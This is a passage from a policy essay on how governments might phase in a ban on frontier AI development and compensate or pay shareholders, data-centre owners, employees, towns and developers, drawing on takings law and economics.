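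Phasing by activity comes closest to Shavell's approach, because the cost of stopping and the harm prevented differ widely between activities. The American bill would immediately halt the development of AI by other AI systems while leaving released chatbots on sale. The MIRI draft allows exceptions for self-driving cars, medical technology and safety testing, in some cases above the computing ceiling. Compliance is hard to check because a developer could describe work on a more capable model as safety research. Scher and colleagues expect inspectors to need physical access to chips at first, and they think secure monitoring built into the chips could take another two to five years to develop.

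Michelman's theory and the insurance theory give only limited support to delays and exemptions. These measures spare the state from valuing model weights, which would lower what Michelman calls settlement costs, but people who live with the continuing danger may also feel exploited. A general delay is also poor insurance because it may do little for an employee whose shares fall on the day of the announcement.

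### Signs that a phase-in is failing

If companies expect a deadline to be extended, they may not prepare for it, and officials may then keep extending it. Suppose companies do nothing during the two-month delay. When it ends, another month would again save $15 billion, because they still have to adjust. Officials who repeat the calculation that justified the delay will grant the extra month, and they could go on doing so indefinitely. They should instead count only what the month would save companies that had prepared. Legislators can also require a new vote for every extension.

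Exemptions can also outlast their purpose. Shavell points out that the Clean Air Act's exemption for old power plants had no time limit. Many plants built before 1970 were still running when he wrote in 2008, and they produced most of the air pollution from power plants. An owner could lose the exemption by making a major change that significantly raised emissions, but not by routine maintenance. Companies and regulators fought in court over what counted as routine maintenance.

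Shavell would have limited how long the exemption lasted or made owners show that they still deserved it. He would also end an exemption when an upgrade makes it cheap to install modern equipment, even if the upgrade adds no pollution.

Developers could prolong the life of an exempt AI model by training it further. The MIRI draft caps the compute for each further training run on an old model but not the total, so ten runs just below the cap would use nearly as much compute as the draft allows for training a new model. Inspectors would have to approve each run, but a cap on total compute would be safer.

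The American bill avoids this problem by barring companies from modifying covered models during the pause. But that could block safety fixes, because a developer that discovers its model can help people make weapons may need to retrain it. The new department could supervise such fixes, though the pause would begin before the department was fully staffed.

Officials could also track how much AI use still depends on exempt models several years after the ban, how many undeclared clusters inspectors find after each stage, and the price of companies that own exempt models. If these companies sell for more than they did before the ban, the exemption may be protecting them from competition as well as from loss.

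## Deciding whom to pay, how much and on what conditions

Even with early notice and some exemptions, a ban will leave people poorer, and officials will have to decide which of them to pay. For each kind of claimant, they could work through five questions:

1. Who bears the loss, after officials subtract what the asset is still worth in lawful use and anything the state has already paid someone else for it?
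2. Would the prospect of payment have made the claimant invest more before the ban?
3. Could the claimant have sold, diversified or bought insurance?
4. Would refusing cause more demoralization than it would cost to settle the claim?
5. Would having to pay improve the government's decision about the ban?

The table applies these questions to seven groups. "For" and "against" refer to paying the group.

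| Claimant | Effect on earlier investment | Need for insurance | Demoralization compared with settlement cost | Effect on the government's decision | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shareholders | Against | Against | Against | For, if officials would ignore the loss | Don't pay |
| Founders | Against | Against, if they could sell | Against | For, if officials would ignore the loss | Don't pay |
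| Data-centre owners | Against | Against, except for some small firms | For, if the state encouraged them to build | For, especially if the state makes them move chips | Pay only for moves and monitoring |
| Lenders | Against | Mostly against | Against | Weakly for | Don't pay |
| Employees with shares they can't sell | Slightly against | For | For | For | Pay a capped sum |
| Host towns | Against | Weakly for | For | For | Help with old debts |
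| Customers | Against | Mostly against | Against | Weakly for | Don't pay |

The theories conflict most over shareholders. Someone who expects governments to pass many mistaken bans might still want the state to compensate shareholders, because legislators would notice such a large expense. The theories conflict over founders too, but promising them compensation is riskier because they decide how much their companies build.

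A ban reduces what data-centre owners earn from training clusters, and most of that loss falls on shareholders. A treaty like MIRI's could also make owners move their chips or accept monitoring equipment. A weather-forecasting firm with 200 chips, for example, might own $6 million of equipment but lose only the $300,000 cost of moving the chips, provided it could keep using them remotely. Reimbursing that $300,000 would hardly affect how many chips anyone buys, and it would discourage officials from ordering pointless moves.

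Host towns might borrow more freely if they expected the national government to cover their losses, so help should cover only debts they took on before the cut-off date. The help could also shrink each year. A town that loses $2 million a year in tax revenue might receive 80% of it in the first year, 60% in the second, and so on down to nothing in the fifth, for a total of $4 million.

A ban would affect many customers, but most would lose little as long as released models stayed lawful. If a million customers each lost $500 and each claim cost $200 to check, the state would spend $200 million checking claims to pay out $500 million. A customer who had paid in advance for a service the ban stopped should first ask the supplier for a refund.

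### Choosing a formula

Suppose a company paid $100 million for a cluster two years before a ban. The cluster would now sell for $75 million if frontier training were still lawful, but it is worth only $35 million in the uses that remain lawful, so the ban has cost the company $40 million. The table shows what the company would receive under each of five formulas. The amounts of the fixed sum and the cap are invented.

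| Formula | Payment | How the claimant could inflate it |
|---|---|---|
| Market value without a ban, minus lawful value | $40 million | Build more, or choose flattering comparisons |
| Cost less depreciation, minus lawful value | $25 million if chips last five years, $32 million if they last six | Buy from a related company at a high price, or claim a longer life |
| A fixed sum for each owner | $20 million | Divide the cluster among several owners |
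| Half the loss, up to a cap of $15 million | $15 million | Divide the cluster, or exaggerate a loss that is below the cap |
| The full loss, but only if the investment was reasonable when made | $40 million or nothing | Argue that nobody could have expected a ban |

American courts generally set compensation at market value when the state takes property. Miceli and Segerson note that this is usually less than owners would have accepted in a voluntary sale, since anyone who valued the property at the market price or less could have sold it already. Many Canadian jurisdictions used to pay what the property was worth to its owner, but stopped because owners could exaggerate that value. Founders could similarly exaggerate their hopes for a company.

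Market value is also ambiguous for anything unique. After President Kennedy's assassination, the government took some of Lee Harvey Oswald's belongings as evidence and had to pay his widow. A district court awarded $3,000, based on the price of similar items. An appeals court raised this to over $17,000, because the link to the crime had made the actual items more valuable. Arbitrators would face the same choice with unreleased model weights. They could base the value on other models of similar size or on whatever made that particular model special.

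Individual valuations may also favor the owners with the most at stake. Miceli and Segerson cite a study of an urban renewal project in Chicago, in which the economist Patricia Munch found that owners of expensive properties received more than market value and owners of cheap ones received less.

Cost less depreciation is easier to audit, but it can differ greatly from the actual loss. If new chips had reduced the old cluster's value to $45 million even without a ban, the ban would have cost the company $10 million, but the company would still receive $25 million under the formula.

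Paying for each chip usually encourages people to buy chips. The state can avoid this by paying only for chips whose serial numbers were on a list that closed before the announcement. It could pay the same amount for every chip of a given type, which would save the cost of valuing clusters one by one.

Partial compensation with a cap suits employees. The employee in the earlier example had $1 million, of which $800,000 was in her employer's shares. If the state paid half of each employee's loss, up to a maximum payment of $300,000, her risk premium would fall from $131,000 to about $34,000. A founder who lost $800 million would also get $300,000, which is too little to affect what the company builds, so officials wouldn't have to decide who counts as a founder. They would need payroll records to check that claimants were employees, though, because other shareholders could otherwise spread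 their shares among relatives and claim several times.

Miceli and Segerson propose compensating the owner for the full loss if the investment was efficient when made, and paying nothing otherwise. In the example of the AI developer facing a 25% chance of a ban, the efficient investment is $9 billion. A developer that invests this amount makes a profit of $15 billion with or without a ban. If it invests more, it loses its right to compensation and its expected profit is at most $9 billion, so it stops at $9 billion. The rule also restrains officials who consider only their budget, because they have to pay $24 billion and will therefore adopt a ban only if they value it at more than that.

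Earlier, Miceli and Segerson proposed paying only when the ban itself was inefficient. Both this rule and paying reasonable investors work in their model, so they would choose between the two on other grounds. Paying reasonable investors seems fairer, but paying only for inefficient bans leaves fewer claims to settle.

Paying only for reasonable investments is risky if courts misjudge what is reasonable. A developer invests 12 if it knows a court will treat 12 as reasonable, but only 6 if it knows the court will allow no more than that. A fixed sum of the wrong size doesn't change how much the developer invests, at least if the developer can't influence the chance of a ban.

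American courts already make a similar judgment about buildings. When a town changes its zoning rules during construction, the builder can often finish if it had a valid permit, had spent a substantial amount and acted in good faith. A builder that rushed to beat the change fails this test. Courts could judge AI developers by what is normal in the industry, but if every developer was overbuilding to keep up with its rivals, they would all meet that standard. A published limit for each period would be more predictable. It would have to fall as a ban became more likely, because efficient investment falls from 9 to 1 when the chance of a ban rises from 25% to 75%.

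### The valuation date

Compensation gives a windfall to investors who bought when no payment was expected. Suppose a share is worth 100 without a ban and nothing with one. If investors put the chance of a ban at 40% and expect no payment, the share trades at 60. If the state then bans the activity and pays shareholders 100, someone who bought at 60 gains 40. But if investors expect a payment of 100 from the start, the share is worth 100 with or without a ban, so a new buyer pays 100 and gains nothing from the payment.

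Michelman compared compensating someone who bought at a discount to refunding the price of a losing lottery ticket. Miceli and Segerson reply that somebody owned the share when the threat first arose and its price fell from 100 to 60. If that owner sold at 60, compensating the buyer later does not help the seller. The seller would have avoided the loss only if buyers had expected full compensation at the time of the sale.

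A state that wanted to protect the earlier owners could pay whoever owned the share just before the ban was threatened. Someone who sold at 60 would receive 40. Someone who could have sold but kept the share would also receive 40, because they chose to take the remaining risk. An employee whose contract prevented a sale could claim for the full 100, subject to any cap. Someone who bought at 60 would receive nothing. Companies keep records of who owned employee shares, but tracing every past owner of a widely traded share would be expensive.

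Miceli and Segerson find that payments based on purchase price would still leave owners with gains and losses. If shareholders were refunded what they paid, an early investor who had paid 5 for the share would get back only 5. Two related funds could also create a bigger claim by selling shares to each other at 300.

The state should also avoid promising to pay shareholders the market price from the eve of the ban, because the promise would hold that price up. If a ban were 99% likely and a share would be worth 100 without it, a speculator who paid 110 would get 110 back from the state if the ban passed and lose 10 if it failed. Bidding up the price would therefore cost the speculator an average of 0.10 a share, and the state would owe an extra 10 on every share. The state can prevent this by setting the valuation date before the announcement.

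### What a court might order

The US Constitution may require payments that none of these tests supports. According to Miceli and Segerson, American courts almost always order compensation when the state physically takes property, however little it takes, but seldom when it only restricts how owners use it. The legal form of a ban therefore affects its cost. Scher and colleagues note that the United States might centralize chips by taking them from their owners for public use, which would require compensation. The government could pay less by leaving the chips with their owners, though the owners might argue that requiring permanent monitoring equipment in their buildings is itself a physical taking.

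The closest precedent for a ban on a whole industry favours the government. Kansas outlawed breweries in the 1880s, and a brewer named Mugler objected that he had built his brewery before the law. The Supreme Court held in 1887 that the state could, without compensating owners, stop uses of property that injure public health, morals or safety.

Later cases are more helpful to owners. In 1992 the Court sided with a developer who had bought two beachfront lots before South Carolina prohibited building on them. It ruled that the state owes compensation when it removes all economically beneficial use of land, unless its nuisance law would already have forbidden that use. The owner of a cluster that can still run released models would struggle to use this ruling, because the cluster keeps some of its value. An owner whose system the state destroys would have a better argument.

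It is uncertain whether the ruling covers anything besides land. Musser (2026) explains in *AI Regulation and the Looming Problem of the Takings Clause* that AI companies rely heavily on trade secrets, because copyright probably doesn't protect model weights and patents cover few of the relevant advances. The Supreme Court decided in *Monsanto* (1984) that trade secrets count as private property. In *Philip Morris*, a later case about cigarette formulas, two appeals judges agreed that Massachusetts had taken the companies' trade secrets but disagreed on whether the total-loss rule applied.

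If that rule doesn't apply, courts consider how much value the owner lost, whether the law upset reasonable expectations backed by investment, and how closely the measure resembles an ordinary seizure. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) warns, without further analysis, that a company's investment in developing a model may entitle it to compensation if the government restricts the model's release. AI companies have begun making this kind of claim. xAI sued California over a law that requires developers to describe their training data in general terms, arguing that the law took its trade secrets without payment. In March 2026 a federal court refused to block the law because xAI hadn't shown that these descriptions threatened any secret. xAI appealed.

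Musser recommends that AI laws include arbitration for compensation claims. In *Philip Morris*, the court struck down the whole statute, which had no procedure for paying the companies. In *Monsanto*, the Supreme Court accepted a system that required pesticide companies to take their claims to arbitration first. Musser is writing about laws that make companies disclose secrets, but the reasoning also applies to a ban. If a ban's supporters leave out a claims procedure to save money, courts could strike down the whole law. Musser also mentions that governments have sometimes avoided paying by invoking an emergency or public health, though courts may not accept either argument for AI.

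A workable procedure might start with a published list of payments for each type of chip and a deadline of perhaps ninety days. Employers would file claims for their staff from payroll records, and most people would receive a standard amount without a hearing. Only large or unusual claims would go to arbitration, with a court as the last resort.

For those claims, the law could require each side to name a figure and the arbitrator to pick one of the two. A company that asked for $200 billion when most of the evidence suggested $100 billion would risk losing to a government offer of $90 billion. This discourages extreme figures from both sides, although the arbitrator might still have to choose between two bad estimates. Companies would want an arbitrator who doesn't work for the department enforcing the ban. The pesticide regulator oversaw the arbitration in *Monsanto*, and the Court accepted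 that, but a similar arrangement would give AI companies reason to suspect the valuations.

### Paying for cooperation

A government may also want to pay people whose losses don't entitle them to compensation, because it needs their help. It might want owners to declare their chips or developers to surrender the weights of dangerous models. The right payment then depends on how tempting it is to hide the asset.

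Suppose hiding an asset gains its owner 3 if nobody finds it and costs 2 if inspectors do. The units could be hundreds of thousands of dollars for a small cluster, or billions for a frontier model. With an 80% chance of detection, the owner can expect to lose 1 by hiding the asset:

0.2 × 3 − 0.8 × 2 = −1

No payment is needed. With a 30% chance of detection, the owner can expect to gain 1.5:

0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 2 = 1.5

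The state must therefore offer owners at least 1.5 to cooperate. Raising the penalty from 2 to 7 would also remove the temptation, but only for owners who could pay it.

These figures apply to chips, because an owner can't both surrender a chip and keep it. But a developer could hand over one copy of a model's weights, take the money and hide another copy, so the state has to offer much more for weights, even if it recovers its payment from everyone it catches.

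| Chance of detection | Payment needed for chips | Payment needed for weights |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 0 |
| 60% | 0 | 0 |
| 45% | 0.75 | 1.67 |
| 30% | 1.5 | 5 |
| 10% | 2.5 | 25 |

Suppose a secret copy of a model's weights is worth 3 to its developer, the penalty for keeping one is 2, and the chance of being caught is 30%. If the state pays 5 for the weights and takes the money back from developers it catches, one that keeps a copy can expect 0.7 × 8 − 0.3 × 2 = 5, the same as an honest one. If the state can't recover the money, no payment is large enough to deter cheating, because the dishonest developer can expect to be 1.5 better off whatever the amount. The state should therefore spread payments for weights over many years and stop them if a copy appears. It may also do better to spend the money on inspectors.

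Small owners would receive most of the payments for chips, because large clusters are hard to hide. According to the treaty notes on the website of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of MIRI, clusters below 100 chips might be quite difficult to find. Scher and colleagues accordingly rate storage and compensation programs as very useful for finding clusters of 16 to 100 H100s within a country and somewhat useful for clusters of 1,000, but don't rely on them for clusters of 10,000 or more. They suggest governments could buy chips outright or subsidize electricity for owners who move chips to monitored sites. They also propose that governments buy broken chips at a reduced price to prevent secret repairs.

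The state wouldn't need to pay ordinary computer owners. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) keeps the limit at 16 H100s, which exempts most household use because one H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer hardware.

Better detection reduces the payment to every owner. Raising the chance of detection from 30% to 60% would save 1.5 per owner, so with a thousand owners it would be worth spending up to 1,500 on inspection. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a registry of chip owners and locations is highly feasible within a year.

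*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes a cheap way to check chips on such a registry. Officials would choose serial numbers at random, ask the owners to send those chips to a testing site at short notice, and return them after checking the numbers. Data centres already remove faulty chips, so this would add little work, and inspectors wouldn't have to travel.

If an owner had secretly sent 16 registered chips abroad and officials requested 5% of all chips, the chance of requesting at least one of the 16 would be about 56%. After two rounds it would be about 81%, enough to make payment unnecessary in the example. The method depends on the owner being unable to bring a requested chip back before the deadline. It therefore works less well against a secret cluster in the same city, where the owner could remove the chip and send it in on time. It also can't find chips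 that nobody registered.

### What these payments encourage

Payments for cooperation create moral hazard of their own. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in mid-2025. If the state pays $150,000 to anyone who declares a set of that size, a trader who can resell the set for more than $350,000 can profit by buying one just to declare it. Paying per set also gives the owner of a 1,000-chip cluster a reason to split it into 62 smaller ones, which are harder to find. Paying per chip, and only for chips bought before the cut-off date, reduces both problems.

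Owners may also wait for a better offer. If the state pays 1.5 in the first month and raises the offer to 2 because few people came forward, next time nobody will come forward in the first month. The state can avoid this by publishing a schedule of payments that decrease over time. Inspectors will probably also get better at finding chips, so the state will need to pay less to get owners to come forward.

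Overinvestment is harder to deter when assets are easy to hide, because the state may have to pay owners to hand them over. A developer that expects generous payment for dangerous weights has more reason to train them, so paying for cooperation can bring back the overinvestment that refusing compensation was meant to prevent. The state could refuse to pay for models trained after the cut-off, but those may be the most dangerous ones, and their developers would have more reason to hide them. For recent models, the state would have to rely on inspection and penalties, or accept some overinvestment in order to get the weights.

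The landowners mentioned earlier, who clear-cut forests before a restriction arrives, pose a similar problem. Miceli and Segerson point out that threatening to withhold a permit doesn't stop them, because nobody can undo the damage, so a promise of compensation may be necessary. But if the payment is too generous, owners put off worthwhile development to collect it. An AI developer might likewise keep a cluster set up for frontier training, instead of switching it to lawful work, to have something to surrender.

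### Support for workers

Employees can lose wages as well as shares. Those who train frontier models could probably find work on smaller ones, though perhaps for less money. A technician at a half-built data centre may have fewer choices.

The state could pay displaced workers part of the difference between their old and new wages for a limited time. The United States has done this for some workers over 50 who lost their jobs because of imports. Suppose the state pays half the difference for two years, up to a total of $30,000. A technician whose pay falls from $80,000 to $60,000 would receive $20,000. A researcher whose pay falls from $500,000 to $300,000 would reach the cap. Workers receive nothing until they take a new job, so they have less reason to stay unemployed than they would with ordinary unemployment benefits. Workers who can't find a job would still need those benefits.

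Retraining makes more sense for technicians and construction workers than for AI researchers, whose skills are already in demand. Giving workers a grant to spend on any recognised course would be simpler than asking officials to predict which jobs will grow. Neither wage support nor retraining would encourage much frontier investment, because companies can't increase the payments by buying more chips. Companies might still offer slightly lower wages if workers knew the state would help them later.

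Researchers also have knowledge that the state can't confiscate. After the Soviet Union collapsed, the United States, the European Union and Japan helped fund civilian research by former weapons scientists, partly to keep them from selling their knowledge abroad. A government could similarly fund safety or medical work for frontier researchers. This would be a payment for cooperation, so it should go to the people whose departure would be most dangerous, even if they are already rich. Some of them would find the offer hard to turn down, though many technicians would resent it.

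### Charging those who gain

A ban also makes some people richer, and taxing their gains could help pay the losers. New Hampshire once let mill builders flood land upstream without the owners' consent if they paid 150% of its market value. The mill builders were easy to identify as the winners, and they paid the landowners directly. The gains from an AI ban would be spread more widely, and many would go to people who are safer or who keep jobs they would have lost to AI. General taxation would only roughly match what those people pay to what they gain.

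Kaplow's objection to taxing winners is strongest for companies that had invested in lawful alternatives, and weaker for companies that profit from an exemption. Suppose an exempt chatbot earned $4 billion a year before the ban and earns $5 billion afterwards because no new rival can enter. The chance to earn that extra $1 billion gives developers a reason to rush out models before a ban. Charging the owner the full $1 billion would remove that reason and leave the owner as well off as before the ban.

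It is hard to know how much of the increase came from the ban, since demand for AI might have grown anyway. If the state allowed a limited number of companies to train above the threshold, for example for medical research, it could auction the permits, and companies would reveal through their bids how much a permit was worth to them. Officials would have to check which companies were safe before the auction, because the bids wouldn't show that.

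An exemption may also leave some danger in place. Hermalin proposed letting owners keep their property if they pay what the public would gain from taking it, so the charge for an exemption would depend on that danger. If withdrawing an exempt model would be worth $2 billion to the public, a company that valued the model at $5 billion would pay the $2 billion and keep it, while one that valued it at $1 billion would give it up. Miceli and Segerson show that this can produce the right decision even when officials ignore the owner's loss.

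For companies that both gain and lose from the ban, subtracting the gain from any compensation would be simpler. A developer that lost $10 billion on unreleased models but gained $4 billion because its existing chatbot faced fewer rivals could claim at most $6 billion. Because the gain would arrive over several years, the state could pay in instalments and reduce the later ones if the chatbot did better than expected.
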